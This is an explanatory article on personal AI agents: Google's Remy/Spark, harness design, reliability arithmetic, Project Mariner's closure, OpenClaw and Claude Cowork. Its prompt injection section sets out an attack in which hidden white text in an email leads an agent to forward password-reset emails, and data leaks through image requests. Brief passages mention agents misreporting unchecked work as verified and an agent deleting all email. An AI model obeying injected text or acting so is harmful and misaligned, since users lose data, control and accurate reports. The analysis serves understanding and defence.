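# Google's "Remy" agent leak and the 2026 race to build personal AI agents

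## What a personal AI agent is and how it works

In early May 2026, Business Insider reported that Google employees were testing an unreleased AI agent internally called Remy. eWeek's *Google’s Gemini May Be Getting a 24/7 AI Agent Called ‘Remy’* (2026) repeated the staff description of it as a "24/7 personal agent for work, school, and daily life". On May 19, Google announced Gemini Spark, which Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026) introduced as "a 24/7 personal AI agent".

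A personal AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out tasks for one person across that person's accounts and apps, often without a prompt for each step. A language model takes in text and produces more text. A chatbot built on one answers a question and waits for the next, while an agent built on the same model can search a mailbox, read a bill, write a draft, add an appointment to a calendar, and start work on its own at a scheduled time. The difference lies mostly in the software around the model. Companies often test such products on their own staff first, a practice called dogfooding. Outsiders learn of them through leaks or through app teardowns, in which someone searches a released app's code for text and features that the company has not yet switched on.

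### The parts of an agent

The software around the model is called the harness. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness that builds the text the model reads, calls tools, tracks the state of the work, and schedules checks and recovery. A tool here is any operation the model can trigger through the harness, such as searching a mailbox, running code or clicking a button.

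OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives a detailed first-hand account of how the harness in the company's coding agent works. Personal agents use the same loop. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools with descriptions, some facts about the agent's environment, and the user's request. The model then produces either a final message or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop repeats until the model produces a final message, which can take hundreds of rounds for a single request.

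The model itself doesn't act on anything directly. Each time Codex calls it, Codex sends the whole history, which keeps growing. Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call, so once the history passes a certain length, Codex compacts it, replacing it with a shorter version. Compaction can lose detail, sometimes badly. Wang and colleagues give the example of a summary that turns "not checked" into "verified".

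The tools work in connected apps, which are services such as Gmail or Dropbox that the user has allowed the agent to read from or act in. According to *Meet Tasks in Gemini*, Google's current product page for these functions, the connections are off until the user turns them on. Many of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. For example, a restaurant-booking company might run an MCP server that offers a few operations, which are added to the tool list in the prompt. The harness's own protections may not cover these added tools. In Codex, the sandbox, which limits the files and networks a program can use, covers only the built-in command-line tool, and Bolin notes that MCP tools have to enforce their own limits.

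A skill is a saved set of instructions that an agent can reuse for a recurring kind of task. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* gives the example of using a travel-booking skill and an email-writing skill together to rebook a room and send the confirmation. Skills are mostly text about which tools to call and in what order, though some include programs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out that neither tools nor skills retain anything about the user. The harness stores that information as memory, which consists of notes on preferences and earlier work, and adds it to later prompts.

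An agent can also start a task without a new request, either at a set time (a schedule) or after an event such as a new email (a trigger). In OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, the scheduler runs in the gateway, the program that stays on and coordinates everything, and not in the model, according to OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks*. The scheduler stores its jobs on disk so that a restart does not lose them, and it wakes the agent when a job is due. An agent described as running "24/7" can therefore be idle most of the day. For checking an inbox, OpenClaw's *Automation* recommends a recurring job every thirty minutes.

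Finally, an agent has approval steps, where it must stop and ask the user before it acts. Google says Spark should ask before actions such as sending messages, modifying data, making purchases and submitting web forms. But Spark can make bulk changes to a user's private to-do items in Google Tasks without confirmation.

### One task from start to finish

In its launch post, Google gave an everyday example of using Spark to go through monthly credit card statements and flag new or hidden subscription fees. Suppose the user also wants a message asking the company behind any such fee to cancel the subscription. Products differ in the details, but an agent handles this task roughly as follows.

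The model receives no input until the scheduler starts the job on the fifth of the month. The harness then opens a session and builds a prompt from the saved request, the date, the tool list, a note from memory listing last month's subscriptions, and perhaps a skill for reading bills. The job can already fail at this point, for example because the statement is a day late or the computer is asleep. Spark allows fifteen running tasks at a time, and a scheduled task does not run if it comes due when fifteen others are running.

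Next the model requests a mailbox search. The harness runs it with the user's access rights and adds the results, a list of senders and subject lines, to the model's input. The model picks an email, and the harness fetches the attachment and converts it to text. The model may pick last month's statement or a fraudster's fake, and the conversion may drop a column or a minus sign. If the statement is only on the bank's website, the agent needs to open a browser and sign in. Spark may pause at the password field and ask the user to take control.

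The model now compares the charges with last month's list to find new ones. The harness may run a small program to do the comparison, which is safer than leaving arithmetic to the model. But merchant names on card statements are cryptic, and a yearly renewal looks new if the agent's memory goes back only one month. Mistakes at this step are easy to miss because nothing crashes. In an experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, researchers planted faults in agents' tools. When a tool returned an open error, the agents reported the problem 91% of the time. When it returned a wrong value that looked believable, they did so only 59% of the time.

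The model then finds an address in the mailbox or on the web and writes the message, and the harness saves the draft. The address may belong to the wrong company, and the draft may include more information than the recipient needs, such as a full card number.

Finally, the model requests the send operation. The harness holds the request and shows the user the recipient and the text for approval. This stop is more reliable when the harness enforces it than when the model is only told to ask first, because a model can fail to follow an instruction. The weak point is now the user, who sees a tidy draft but not the statement behind it. Wang and colleagues also cite a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, who felt confident while missing defects with no visible signs. If the user approves, the harness sends the message and records the result, and the model writes a closing note.

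### Why long tasks are hard

That job might take 20 steps. If every step has to succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, a job of *N* steps succeeds with probability *p*ᴺ. A 20-step job would then succeed about 36% of the time at 95% per step, and about 82% of the time at 99%. At 99% per step, a job is more likely to fail than succeed once it reaches 69 steps.

Real agents depart from this arithmetic in both directions. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a similar model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He argued that agents on a set of research-engineering tasks failed at a constant rate for each minute the work would take a human, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one task has a 25% chance of completing a task twice as long. He abandoned that view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026),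 because a better statistical fit suggested that the failure rate falls as a task proceeds. Zhao has since shown, in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), that the data cannot settle the matter, because averaging over easy and hard tasks makes the failure rate appear to fall even if it is constant within each task. Zhao also ran four experiments with two open models and found that asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the same first steps. Longer input seems to account for much of that drop.

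The assumption that errors at each step are independent is weaker. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), people marked the first mistake in 2,518 agent runs, mostly terminal work and software repair. After a first mistake, the agents still completed the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the error. After a wrong step, the next was about 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Household errands may go differently, but an agent that misreads a statement could likewise get a fee wrong and then send a wrong email.

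Checking each step helps if the checker is good enough. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, puts it in a formula. Let *c* be the share of errors the checker catches, *r* the share of caught errors that the agent then repairs, *f* the share of correct steps the checker wrongly flags, and *b* the chance that such a false alarm ends in damage. Per-step success becomes

*p′* = *p*(1 − *fb*) + (1 − *p*)*cr*.

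If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and a checker catches 80% of errors, 75% of which are then repaired, the success rate rises to 98% per step and about 67% over twenty steps. That assumes no false alarms. If the checker also flags one correct step in twenty, and half of those false alarms spoil the step, the twenty-step rate falls to about 41%, compared with about 36% without a checker. Real checkers can be much weaker. In an agent sold by Dastidar's own company, the spreadsheet checker caught roughly a fifth of failing tasks, and checking added 1.5 percentage points to the score. When the model that had done the work also checked it, the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two.

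Retrying also has limits. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper on robots, models a loop in which an evaluator with accuracy *α* judges each attempt and orders another if it sees a failure. Each retry helps less than the one before. If a single attempt at a step succeeds with probability *p*, the step's success rate with unlimited retries approaches *pα* / [*pα* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *α*)]. With *p* at 95% and *α* at 90%, that is about 99.4% per step, or 89% over twenty steps. If the evaluator is right only half the time, retrying doesn't help at all. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which is optimistic, because an agent that has misread a merchant's name once will probably misread it again.

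Some steps are dangerous to repeat. If the harness sends the cancellation but the confirmation gets lost, it can mistake the missing confirmation for a failure. Retrying without checking then sends a second message or, if the step was a payment, pays twice. In one benchmark that Wang and colleagues report, such retries duplicated the action's outside effect in 53% of trials. The harness can avoid this by first checking whether the action went through, or by labelling each action so that the receiving service can recognise a repeat.

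A different approach is to run the whole task several times and have a separate model pick the best attempt. Rahman and colleagues trained a small verifier for this, which raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, from 81.8% to 90.2%. The method suits drafts and reports, but not actions like sending email, because the rejected attempts can't be undone.

### Prompt injection

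Unlike these accidental failures, prompt injection is an attack in which text the agent reads, such as an email or web page, contains instructions that the agent then follows. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term, traces the weakness to models receiving the user's request, the tool results and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, the small units of text a model processes. Harnesses label the parts of a prompt by origin and rank, but models cannot reliably use these labels to determine whose instructions to follow.

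In the credit card job, the attacker needs only the user's email address. They send a message with "card statement" in the subject line. In the body, white text on a white background tells the assistant to forward password-reset emails to another address. The assistant's search for the statement finds this message, the harness pastes it into the prompt, and the model may treat the hidden text as part of its task.

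An attacker can steal data through an agent that has all three parts of Willison's "trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text that strangers control, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft. An agent that reads only trusted files receives no instructions from an attacker, and one that cannot communicate has no way to pass secrets on. A personal agent has all three almost by definition, since people want it to read and answer their mail. Requiring approval before each email blocks only one way of sending data out. The agent could still leak data by requesting an image from an attacker's website, because the web address can contain the stolen data.

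Willison wrote in June 2025 that nobody knew how to prevent such attacks with complete reliability. In its current guidance for Spark, Google describes several defences, such as limiting browsing to sites relevant to the task, but acknowledges that they do not guarantee protection. It tells users that their own supervision matters most.

### Where the agent runs

Where an agent runs partly determines what it can access, and therefore what an attacker or a mistake could affect through it. Agents usually run on the user's own computer, on a virtual machine (a simulated computer in a data centre) that the provider rents or runs, or in a web browser. A browser agent uses web pages as a person does, by reading, clicking, typing and scrolling.

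| | Own computer | Virtual machine in the cloud | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | The user's hardware, plus model use unless the model is local too | Subscription or usage limits | Usually part of a subscription; many model calls per page |
| Reach | Local files, programs and connected apps | Connected apps and uploaded files | Almost any website, including those without a connector |
| Privacy | Files stay at home, except what the harness sends to the model | The provider handles the data; the user's other files are out of reach | In the user's own browser, every site where the user is signed in |
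| Laptop shut | Stops | Continues | Stops, unless the browser is remote |

*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis of OpenClaw* (2026) describes OpenClaw as a self-hosted assistant that can send email, control a browser and work with local files, and that its owner talks to through ordinary messaging apps. It runs around the clock if it is installed on a computer that stays on.

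Spark is the second kind, and its launch post emphasized that it keeps working when the user's laptop is closed. According to Google Cloud's notes for business customers, which Willison (2026) quoted the day after the launch, each task runs in a fresh, isolated virtual machine, and the agent never sees login credentials. This keeps one task's data away from the next, but it doesn't stop the agent from following an injected instruction to misuse an app it is allowed to use.

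Most products now mix the three. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code on Anthropic's servers but needs the desktop app open to use local files or the user's browser. Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Cowork* says that a recurring task with a local folder attached runs only while the computer is awake and the app is open. Tasks scheduled in the cloud cannot use local folders, according to Anthropic's *What to expect with remote execution in Claude Cowork*. An earlier version could schedule tasks only on the user's computer, and TechRadar's *Claude Cowork can now handle all your recurring work tasks* warned that it skipped tasks while the computer slept and ran them after it woke.

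Spark's browsing is also split between the user's computer and Google's cloud. In the user's own Chrome, Spark can use every site where the user is signed in, but the computer has to stay on. If the user closes the lid, Spark may switch to a remote browser in Google's cloud and continue until a website asks for a login, when the task waits for the user. Google keeps the remote browser's login cookies for later sessions unless the user deletes them. This is convenient for repeat tasks, such as getting next month's statement, but it leaves a signed-in session on a machine the user does not own.

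## December 2024 to May 2026: Google's earlier agents and the end of Project Mariner

Google's first public agent for the web was Project Mariner, a research prototype from its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, that operated the Chrome browser for the user. Google introduced it in December 2024 and closed it on May 4, 2026, about two weeks before announcing Spark. Between Mariner's launch and closure, Google built similar functions into the Gemini app and Chrome itself. Journalists mostly took the closure as a sign that browser agents had disappointed, while Google presented it as a transfer of technology.

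### How Mariner worked

Mariner began as an experimental Chrome extension for a group of trusted testers. In *Introducing Gemini 2.0* (2024), Demis Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind wrote that it interpreted both the pixels on the screen and the page's text, code, images and forms. The pixels show what a person would see, including a pop-up covering a button. The code adds the exact wording and can distinguish a postcode box from a phone-number box, but much of it never appears on screen.

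Google DeepMind's *Project Mariner* divides the agent's work into observing, planning and acting, and gives a shopping errand as an example. Mariner looks through Google Drive for a family recipe, notes which ingredients the user is missing, and adds them to a cart on the grocery site Instacart. Every click can change the page, so the agent has to observe it again before each action.

The first version of Project Mariner could type, scroll or click only in the active tab, so it tied up the browser while it worked. It asked for confirmation before sensitive actions such as purchases. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu conceded that it was slow and not always accurate. To defend against prompt injection, Google was trying to train the model to prioritise the user's instructions over any in emails or web pages.

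On WebVoyager, a benchmark of complete tasks on real websites, Mariner scored 83.5%, which Google said was the best result at the time. OpenAI reported 87% in January 2025 for the model behind its browser agent, Operator, and Google reported about 89% that October for a computer-use model it released to developers. The companies ran these tests themselves on live websites, which change, so a gap of a few points is weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

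At its I/O developer conference in May 2025, Google announced a version of Project Mariner whose browsers ran on virtual machines in the cloud. According to Google's *How to use Project Mariner*, the user typed a task into a web page, and Mariner could run up to ten tasks at once, each with a live view and a written list of steps. The user could pause a task, take it over or replay it later. If Mariner needed an answer from the user, it stopped and put the task in a list marked "Needs attention".

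The update also added "teach and repeat", which let users record their screen while doing a task and explaining it aloud. Mariner turned the recording into a list of steps that the user could edit and run again, an early form of the skills described in section 1. Recording still required the Chrome extension, but the saved task ran in the cloud.

Running ten tasks at once freed the user's browser but made supervision harder. Google warned that Mariner might fail to ask for confirmation when it should, and told users to supervise it closely during important tasks or on sensitive sites, which nobody can do across ten browsers at once. If each task succeeded at the WebVoyager rate, independently of the others, all ten would succeed only about 16% of the time, and on average one or two would fail. Everyday tasks may be easier or harder than the benchmark's, but the user would still have to check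 all ten results to find any failures.

Mariner was available only to adults in the United States with a personal Google account and a subscription to AI Ultra, Google's most expensive plan. 9to5Google (2025) reported a price of $249.99 a month, with an introductory rate of $124.99 for three months, or about $2,625 for the first year. Mariner therefore never had a mass-market trial. The plan also included many other features, such as video generation, so its price is weak evidence of what people would have paid for Mariner alone.

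### Google's other steps towards an assistant that acts

A year before it closed the Mariner prototype, Google was planning to spread Mariner's abilities across its products. Sundar Pichai, the company's chief executive, set out the plan in *Google I/O 2025* (2025) under the heading "Project Mariner → Agent Mode". Developers would get Mariner's computer-use functions through the Gemini API, which lets outside software use Google's models. Two automation companies, Automation Anywhere and UiPath, were already testing these functions.

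Subscribers would get an experimental Agent Mode in the Gemini app. In Pichai's example of apartment hunting, the agent would adjust the search filters on the web pages of a site like Zillow, then use MCP to connect directly to the service, read the listings and schedule a tour.

In November 2025 Google released Gemini Agent, an experimental feature, alongside its Gemini 3 model. Only AI Ultra subscribers in the United States could use it. It could browse the web and work in Gmail and other Google apps. To book a rental car, for example, it could find the flight details in the user's email, compare prices and prepare the booking, but the user confirmed the purchase. The Verge's *Google shuts down Project Mariner* lists Gemini Agent among the tools with features powered by Mariner. Google Cloud's Gemini agent for work, which came in October 2026, is a separate product.

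In December 2025, Google Labs opened an experiment called CC, which emailed users a summary of the day ahead each morning, based on their Gmail, Calendar and Drive. Users could reply with requests. Unlike Mariner, CC did not operate a browser, and it started work on a schedule instead of waiting for the user to type a task. CC led to Daily Brief, a later Google digest of the same kind.

Personal Intelligence followed in January 2026. With the user's permission, it let Gemini draw on Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search to answer questions. Someone at a tyre shop could ask about their car, and Gemini could find the licence plate in a photo. In May 2025, Pichai had called the idea "personal context" and cited Gmail replies based on the user's old emails and files as an early use. Personal Intelligence supplied information about the user but did not itself carry out tasks.

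Later that month Google added auto browse, the closest successor to the original Mariner extension, to Chrome for paying subscribers in the United States. Auto browse clicked through multi-step tasks in the user's own browser, where the user was already signed in to many sites, and paused before steps such as a purchase.

By the spring of 2026, Google had most parts of a personal agent, but in separate products. CC ran on a schedule, Personal Intelligence could search the user's data, Gemini Agent worked across apps, and auto browse operated the browser. A subscriber who wanted all of these functions had to know which product provided each one.

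### The staff moves and the shutdown

In March 2026 Wired reported that Google had moved some of the people working on Mariner to higher-priority projects. MediaPost attributes this detail to two people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *Google pulls back on browser AI*, Google confirmed the changes and said it would use the expertise in other products, including Gemini Agent. The Decoder described the move in the context of the industry's shift towards OpenClaw and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

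Shopifreaks' *Google disbands its Project Mariner browser agent team* (2026) overstated the news in its headline, since the reports described some staff moving and a team being restructured. Google was also still preparing for agents like Mariner to visit websites. It added Google-Agent to its public list of programs that fetch web pages at a user's request, and Search Engine Journal's *Why New Google-Agent May Be A Pivot Related To OpenClaw Trend* reported that Mariner would use it. The article suggested that Google might be turning Mariner towards competition with OpenClaw, which fits the timing but is a commentator's inference.

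Google closed Mariner without warning on Monday, May 4, according to a PCMag report reprinted in APH Networks' *Google Closes Project Mariner, Web Browsing AI Shut Down Earlier This Week* (2026). On the landing page, Google thanked users, wrote that "its technology voyaged to other Google products", and directed users to Gemini Agent for "complex tasks".

Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026) credits an X user with first spotting the shutdown message. The article dates Mariner's debut to I/O 2025, but that was when Google announced the cloud version. The prototype had been public for almost 17 months by the time of the shutdown.

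### How many people used browser agents

Two usage figures circulated with the news about Mariner, but neither is about Mariner. The better documented one is for ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025 to carry out tasks for subscribers with its own browser. The Information's *What Went Wrong With OpenAI's Year of Agents?*, published around January 2026, cites a person with knowledge of the product who said it peaked near its launch at four million paying weekly users, about 11% of the 35 million people who then paid for ChatGPT and used it weekly. A few months later the number was below one million.

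The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* repeated these numbers at the end of January, and they appeared again in the March coverage of Mariner. All these accounts probably come from the same unnamed person, so the repetition doesn't confirm the numbers. Shopifreaks placed the drop in users "in recent months", but it was no longer recent by March, since The Information's account dates it to the second half of 2025.

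The Information also reported that OpenAI had wanted 10% of ChatGPT's 680 million weekly users to use the agent. That meant 68 million people, almost twice the number of paying users. OpenAI could not have reached the goal while only subscribers had access, so missing it is weak evidence about the agent's quality. The drop among people who had already tried it is stronger evidence of disappointment. The same source said that people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose browser agent. The Decoder also cited problems with speed, reliability and security.

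The figure for Comet, the AI browser from the search company Perplexity, is less reliable. Shopifreaks reported on March 20, 2026 that Comet had "reached just 2.8 million", apparently following Wired, but did not say where the number came from or what period it covered. It could mean weekly users, monthly users or everyone who had ever tried Comet. It may also include people who used the browser without using its agent. Three months earlier, *State of Consumer AI 2025*, by two partners at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had put the total at "more than a million users" (Moore and Moore, 2025). The two numbers may measure different things, but they give no sign of a decline.

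Data from Comet's first months point to growth in the use of its agent. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (2025), a study by researchers at Perplexity and Harvard, covers hundreds of millions of queries between July 9 and October 22, 2025. The last three weeks, about a fifth of that period, account for half of all requests to the agent. Some of that growth reflects wider access, since Perplexity opened Comet to everyone on October 2. The early users were also unusually keen. On average, people in the July launch group made nine times as many agent requests as those who joined in October, though they had also had more time to make them. The study ended too early to show whether the October users stayed, and Perplexity had an interest in the result.

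ChatGPT agent lost most of its users within months. Comet grew in its first months, but it stayed small beside Chrome, and whether it kept growing is unclear. OpenAI's AI browser, Atlas, also seems to have had a slow start. Moore and Moore cite an estimate that fewer than 5% of ChatGPT users had visited the Atlas download page by December 2025, when the browser was available only on Macs.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had many more users than ChatGPT agent. It passed five million weekly users at the end of May 2026 and reached roughly eight million by mid-July, according to OpenAI executives' counts collected by The Next Web (2026). More than a million of them used it for work other than software. The comparison is loose because the counts are OpenAI's own and come from a later period with better models. Still, they show that people would use an agent regularly when they knew what it was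 for.

### Screenshots, text commands and programming interfaces

The usual technical explanation for browser agents' problems is that they work from screenshots. Android Authority wrote that Mariner took screenshots frequently, and that such agents need a lot of computing power, run slowly and sometimes select the wrong option. Shopifreaks wrote that coding agents are faster and more reliable because they work through text commands. Neither article gives measurements.

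An agent can plausibly work more reliably through a programming interface than through a browser, because it needs fewer steps. Suppose a user wants to move a dentist's appointment in their calendar. Through the calendar's programming interface, the agent needs about two calls, one to find the event and one to change its time. The service replies in a fixed format and returns an error if something fails. Through the browser, the agent opens the calendar, finds the right week, opens the event, changes the date and time, saves, and checks the result. That might take 12 actions, and after most of them the agent has to view the page again and make another call to the model. If each call or action works 99% of the time, both calls succeed about 98% of the time, while all 12 browser actions succeed about 89% of the time. The browser route also costs more, because the model has more observations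 to process.

In this example, most of the disadvantage comes from the number of steps. Relying on screenshots adds to it, since the agent can misjudge where a button is, but an agent that read only the page's code would still have to go through the same menus. The full code of a busy shopping page can also use more tokens than a screenshot. Mariner read page elements as well as pixels, so calling it a screenshot agent is incomplete.

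Tests of other browsers support a version of this explanation. Bloomberg reporters used Atlas, Comet and similar products for a month, and reported in *AI Browsers Aren't Smart Enough Yet to Take Over the Internet* (2025) that they were occasionally buggy and had trouble with some seemingly simple requests. According to EMARKETER's *AI browser adoption could create new discovery rules for brands*, the browsers handled searches and summaries well but struggled with pop-ups and complex page layouts, falling back on screenshots and text recognition when they could not interpret a page. They sometimes paused for long stretches or got stuck in loops. The underlying difficulty was that the pages were designed for people.

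That was in December 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Better models make fewer mistakes per step, which helps the browser route most because it has more steps, but it still has to go through those extra steps.

The popularity of coding agents is weaker evidence than it looks, because they mostly do different work. Programmers' files and commands are already text, but a dentist's online booking form usually has no command-line equivalent, and the clinic may not offer an API. Without either, a patient has to use a browser agent or fill in the form by hand.

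*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* found that five websites or services accounted for 97% of agent requests about music, so direct connections to those five would cover nearly all of them. In other categories, the top five accounted for much less: 28% of requests to manage accounts, which includes signing up and changing settings, and 35% of requests to buy services. Nobody is likely to build a connector for each of the remaining sites, but a browser agent can use them slowly.

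Companies have since kept browser control as one tool among several. At I/O in May 2026, two weeks after Mariner closed, Google (2026) promoted auto browse as part of Chrome. It also argued that websites should give browser agents more guidance, to remove some of the guesswork about buttons and menus. Spark can also use a browser.

Anthropic made a similar move in August 2026, when it put a web browser inside its Claude desktop app for Claude Cowork to use. Many routine tasks then no longer needed the company's Chrome extension, according to *Anthropic Is Quietly Cutting Google Out of the Equation* (Wright, 2026). Anthropic already had one of the most successful text-based agents, and would have had little reason to build a browser if text commands could do everything.

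The technical explanation therefore holds for tasks that an agent can do through either a website or a good programming interface, because clicking through the website is usually slower, more expensive and more likely to fail. It does not explain the whole fall in ChatGPT agent's use, since The Information's source blamed confusion about the product's purpose. Nor does it justify dropping browser control from an agent that also has other tools.

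### Shut down or absorbed

Google shut down Project Mariner, apparently without notice. Subscribers lost the page where they could run and replay ten browser tasks, and the substitute, Gemini Agent, had a different design. The word "voyaged" in the farewell message made the closure sound gentler than it was, since Google had moved staff to work it considered more important.

Even so, "absorbed" describes Mariner better. Google announced in May 2025 that it would move the technology into the Gemini app and the Gemini API, long before the staff changes or the rise of OpenClaw, so it did not invent this explanation when it closed Mariner. By then, Gemini Agent had features powered by Mariner, and Chrome had its own browser agent. Only Google can know how much of Mariner's code or training survives in them. Google did give up the idea of a browser agent as a separate product, with its own web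 page and its own list of tasks.

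## November 2025 to April 2026: OpenClaw, Claude Cowork and the pressure on Google

While Google was spreading Mariner's functions across its products, an Austrian programmer named Peter Steinberger spent a weekend writing a program that let him reach an AI model through WhatsApp. He published it in late November 2025. By the end of January 2026, it had been renamed OpenClaw and had more than 100,000 stars (public bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anthropic launched Claude Cowork that same month. By April, Google was trying to catch up, according to leaks from inside the company.

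### How OpenClaw works

OpenClaw is a harness with no model of its own, so its owner has to connect one. When the project announced its current name on January 30, owners could message OpenClaw through WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord, Slack and Teams, and run it on a laptop, a home server or a rented cloud server. It is open source, so anyone can read the code, change it and run it for free, though the model usually costs money.

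Suppose someone on a train wants to send their accountant a tax form saved on their home computer. They type the request into WhatsApp. The gateway on the home computer receives the message, and the agent finds the form, emails it and reports back to the phone. According to unsigned technical notes on the site Agentway, one gateway holds all the owner's messaging connections, so the owner can reach the same agent from any of them.

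The owner chooses the model, which can be Claude, one of OpenAI's GPT models, the Chinese model DeepSeek or a small open model on the same computer. The owner can also assign a cheaper model to routine checks. Each skill is a folder, and skills the owner has put in the agent's workspace take precedence over those that came with the program.

OpenClaw also stores its memory in text files. Its September 2026 documentation describes a file of lasting facts and decisions, which the agent loads at the start of each session, and a set of dated daily notes. Owners can correct or delete entries in any text editor. The model may not follow a remembered instruction, though, so the documentation refers owners who need a firm rule to the approval and sandbox settings.

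The agent also starts work by itself, through what OpenClaw calls the heartbeat. The gateway prompts the model to read a short checklist every 30 minutes by default, or every hour for people who log in with an Anthropic account. A sample checklist in OpenClaw's documentation includes a quick look for urgent messages and, in the daytime, a light check-in with the owner. If nothing needs attention, the model replies with a fixed code word, which the gateway discards without showing the owner. Any other reply counts as an alert. As of April 2026, a fresh installation ran these checks but delivered no alerts until the owner chose where to send them.

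Heartbeats can be expensive because each one is a full round of work for the model. According to the documentation, a check uses about 100,000 tokens if it includes the whole conversation history and 2,000 to 5,000 if it starts with an empty one. At 48 checks a day, that comes to about 4.8 million tokens with the full history, or 96,000 to 240,000 without it. To save money, the gateway skips the check if the checklist file exists but is empty.

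### What was new and what was newly combined

Nearly all of OpenClaw's parts already existed. According to Agentway, OpenClaw based its core agent program on an earlier project, pi-mono, and connected to WhatsApp and Telegram through existing software libraries. Programmers have run scheduled jobs for decades. ChatGPT agent could operate a browser in July 2025, and Google's CC was sending users a morning summary of their email before most of them had heard of OpenClaw.

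The heartbeat is the feature most likely to be new. A scheduled job gives the model a specific instruction, such as "summarise my email at eight", while the heartbeat has it check whether anything needs attention. It usually shouldn't send a message. Somebody may well have built this before on a small scale, but the large companies' assistants mostly responded to requests or ran jobs the user had set up.

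The combination of features mattered more than any one of them. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* recounts that people used the agent to send email, manage calendars and check in for flights from chat apps they already had open. The messaging link let owners use it away from their computers, while access to those computers let it carry out tasks rather than only chat. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* also attributes OpenClaw's importance to more than any single feature, but it goes too far in calling it the first autonomous agent to leave the research lab, since millions of subscribers had been using ChatGPT agent half a year earlier.

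The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) explained the excitement differently. People wanted to build things on their own machines, and they wanted the kind of autonomous assistant that big consumer companies could not release because it was too unpredictable. Evans wrote that such an assistant, if asked to tidy the inbox, might delete all the email. On this account, OpenClaw appealed to people partly because it let them take a risk that Google or Apple would not take on their behalf. In the January announcement, its developers told users that prompt injection was still unsolved, and a maintainer warned anyone who couldn't use a command line to stay away. The agent's security record over the following months justified the warning.

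### Five names and 250,000 stars

Steinberger first published the program as Warelay, short for "WhatsApp Relay". It became Clawdis in December and Clawdbot on January 2, named after Clawd, an assistant whose own name was a pun on Anthropic's Claude. After Anthropic's lawyers asked for a change, it became Moltbot on January 27, a reference to lobsters molting. Steinberger never liked that name and changed it to OpenClaw three days later. Some early articles therefore use an earlier name for the same software.

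OpenClaw's star count rose at a rate rarely seen on GitHub. It had passed 100,000 by January 30, and Scientific American reported 116,000 at about the same time. On February 15, Willison (2026) counted 196,000 stars, 600 contributors and 10,000 commits, or saved changes to the code, less than three months after the first commit. The project had 247,000 stars on March 2. Soon afterwards it passed 250,000 and overtook React, a widely used toolkit for building web pages, as the most-starred software project on the site (Tianzhou, *OpenClaw Surpasses React to Become the Most-Starred Software Project on GitHub*).

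The dated star counts suggest that growth was slowing, though Tianzhou saw no sign of it. Between January 30 and February 15 the project gained 5,000 to 6,000 stars a day, depending on which starting figure is used. From then until March 2 it gained about 3,400 a day, which is still unusually fast for free software. These figures don't measure the number of users, because many people star a project without installing it.

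Businesses quickly began promoting products based on OpenClaw. The owner of ai.com, who had paid $70 million for the domain, advertised an easy-to-use version in a Super Bowl commercial, but Willison thought it looked like vaporware because visitors could only reserve a name. In China, Tencent and Z.ai announced services based on OpenClaw, and in March the authorities restricted OpenClaw's use at banks and state agencies. Evans, who noted the Chinese craze that month, compared OpenClaw to desktop Linux, the free operating system that engineers have promised for 25 years to make ready for ordinary people.

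Steinberger seems to have had a similar worry. On the weekend of February 14 and 15 he announced that he was joining OpenAI, having talked to the major labs in San Francisco the week before. In his post, he said he wanted to build "an agent that even my mum can use", which would take access to the newest models and research and more thought about safety. He could see OpenClaw becoming a huge company, but he had already spent 13 years on one company and didn't want to do it again.

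OpenAI hired OpenClaw's developer, Peter Steinberger, but did not buy the project, although Evans wrote that it had "bought out the founder". Steinberger planned to move OpenClaw to a foundation, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that it would stay open source with the company's support (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). Altman also expected personal agents to become a core part of OpenAI's products soon, according to The Decoder's *OpenClaw developer Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI to build AI agents*. That was probably the more worrying part for Google, since a popular hobby project might fade, but its author now worked for the company with the best-known chatbot.

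### Claude Cowork

Anthropic had developed the same kind of product from Claude Code, its programming tool, which works in a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. Developers used it to write code, as Anthropic had expected, but they soon used it for almost everything else too. According to Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), this prompted the company to build a simpler version on the same foundations for people who don't program.

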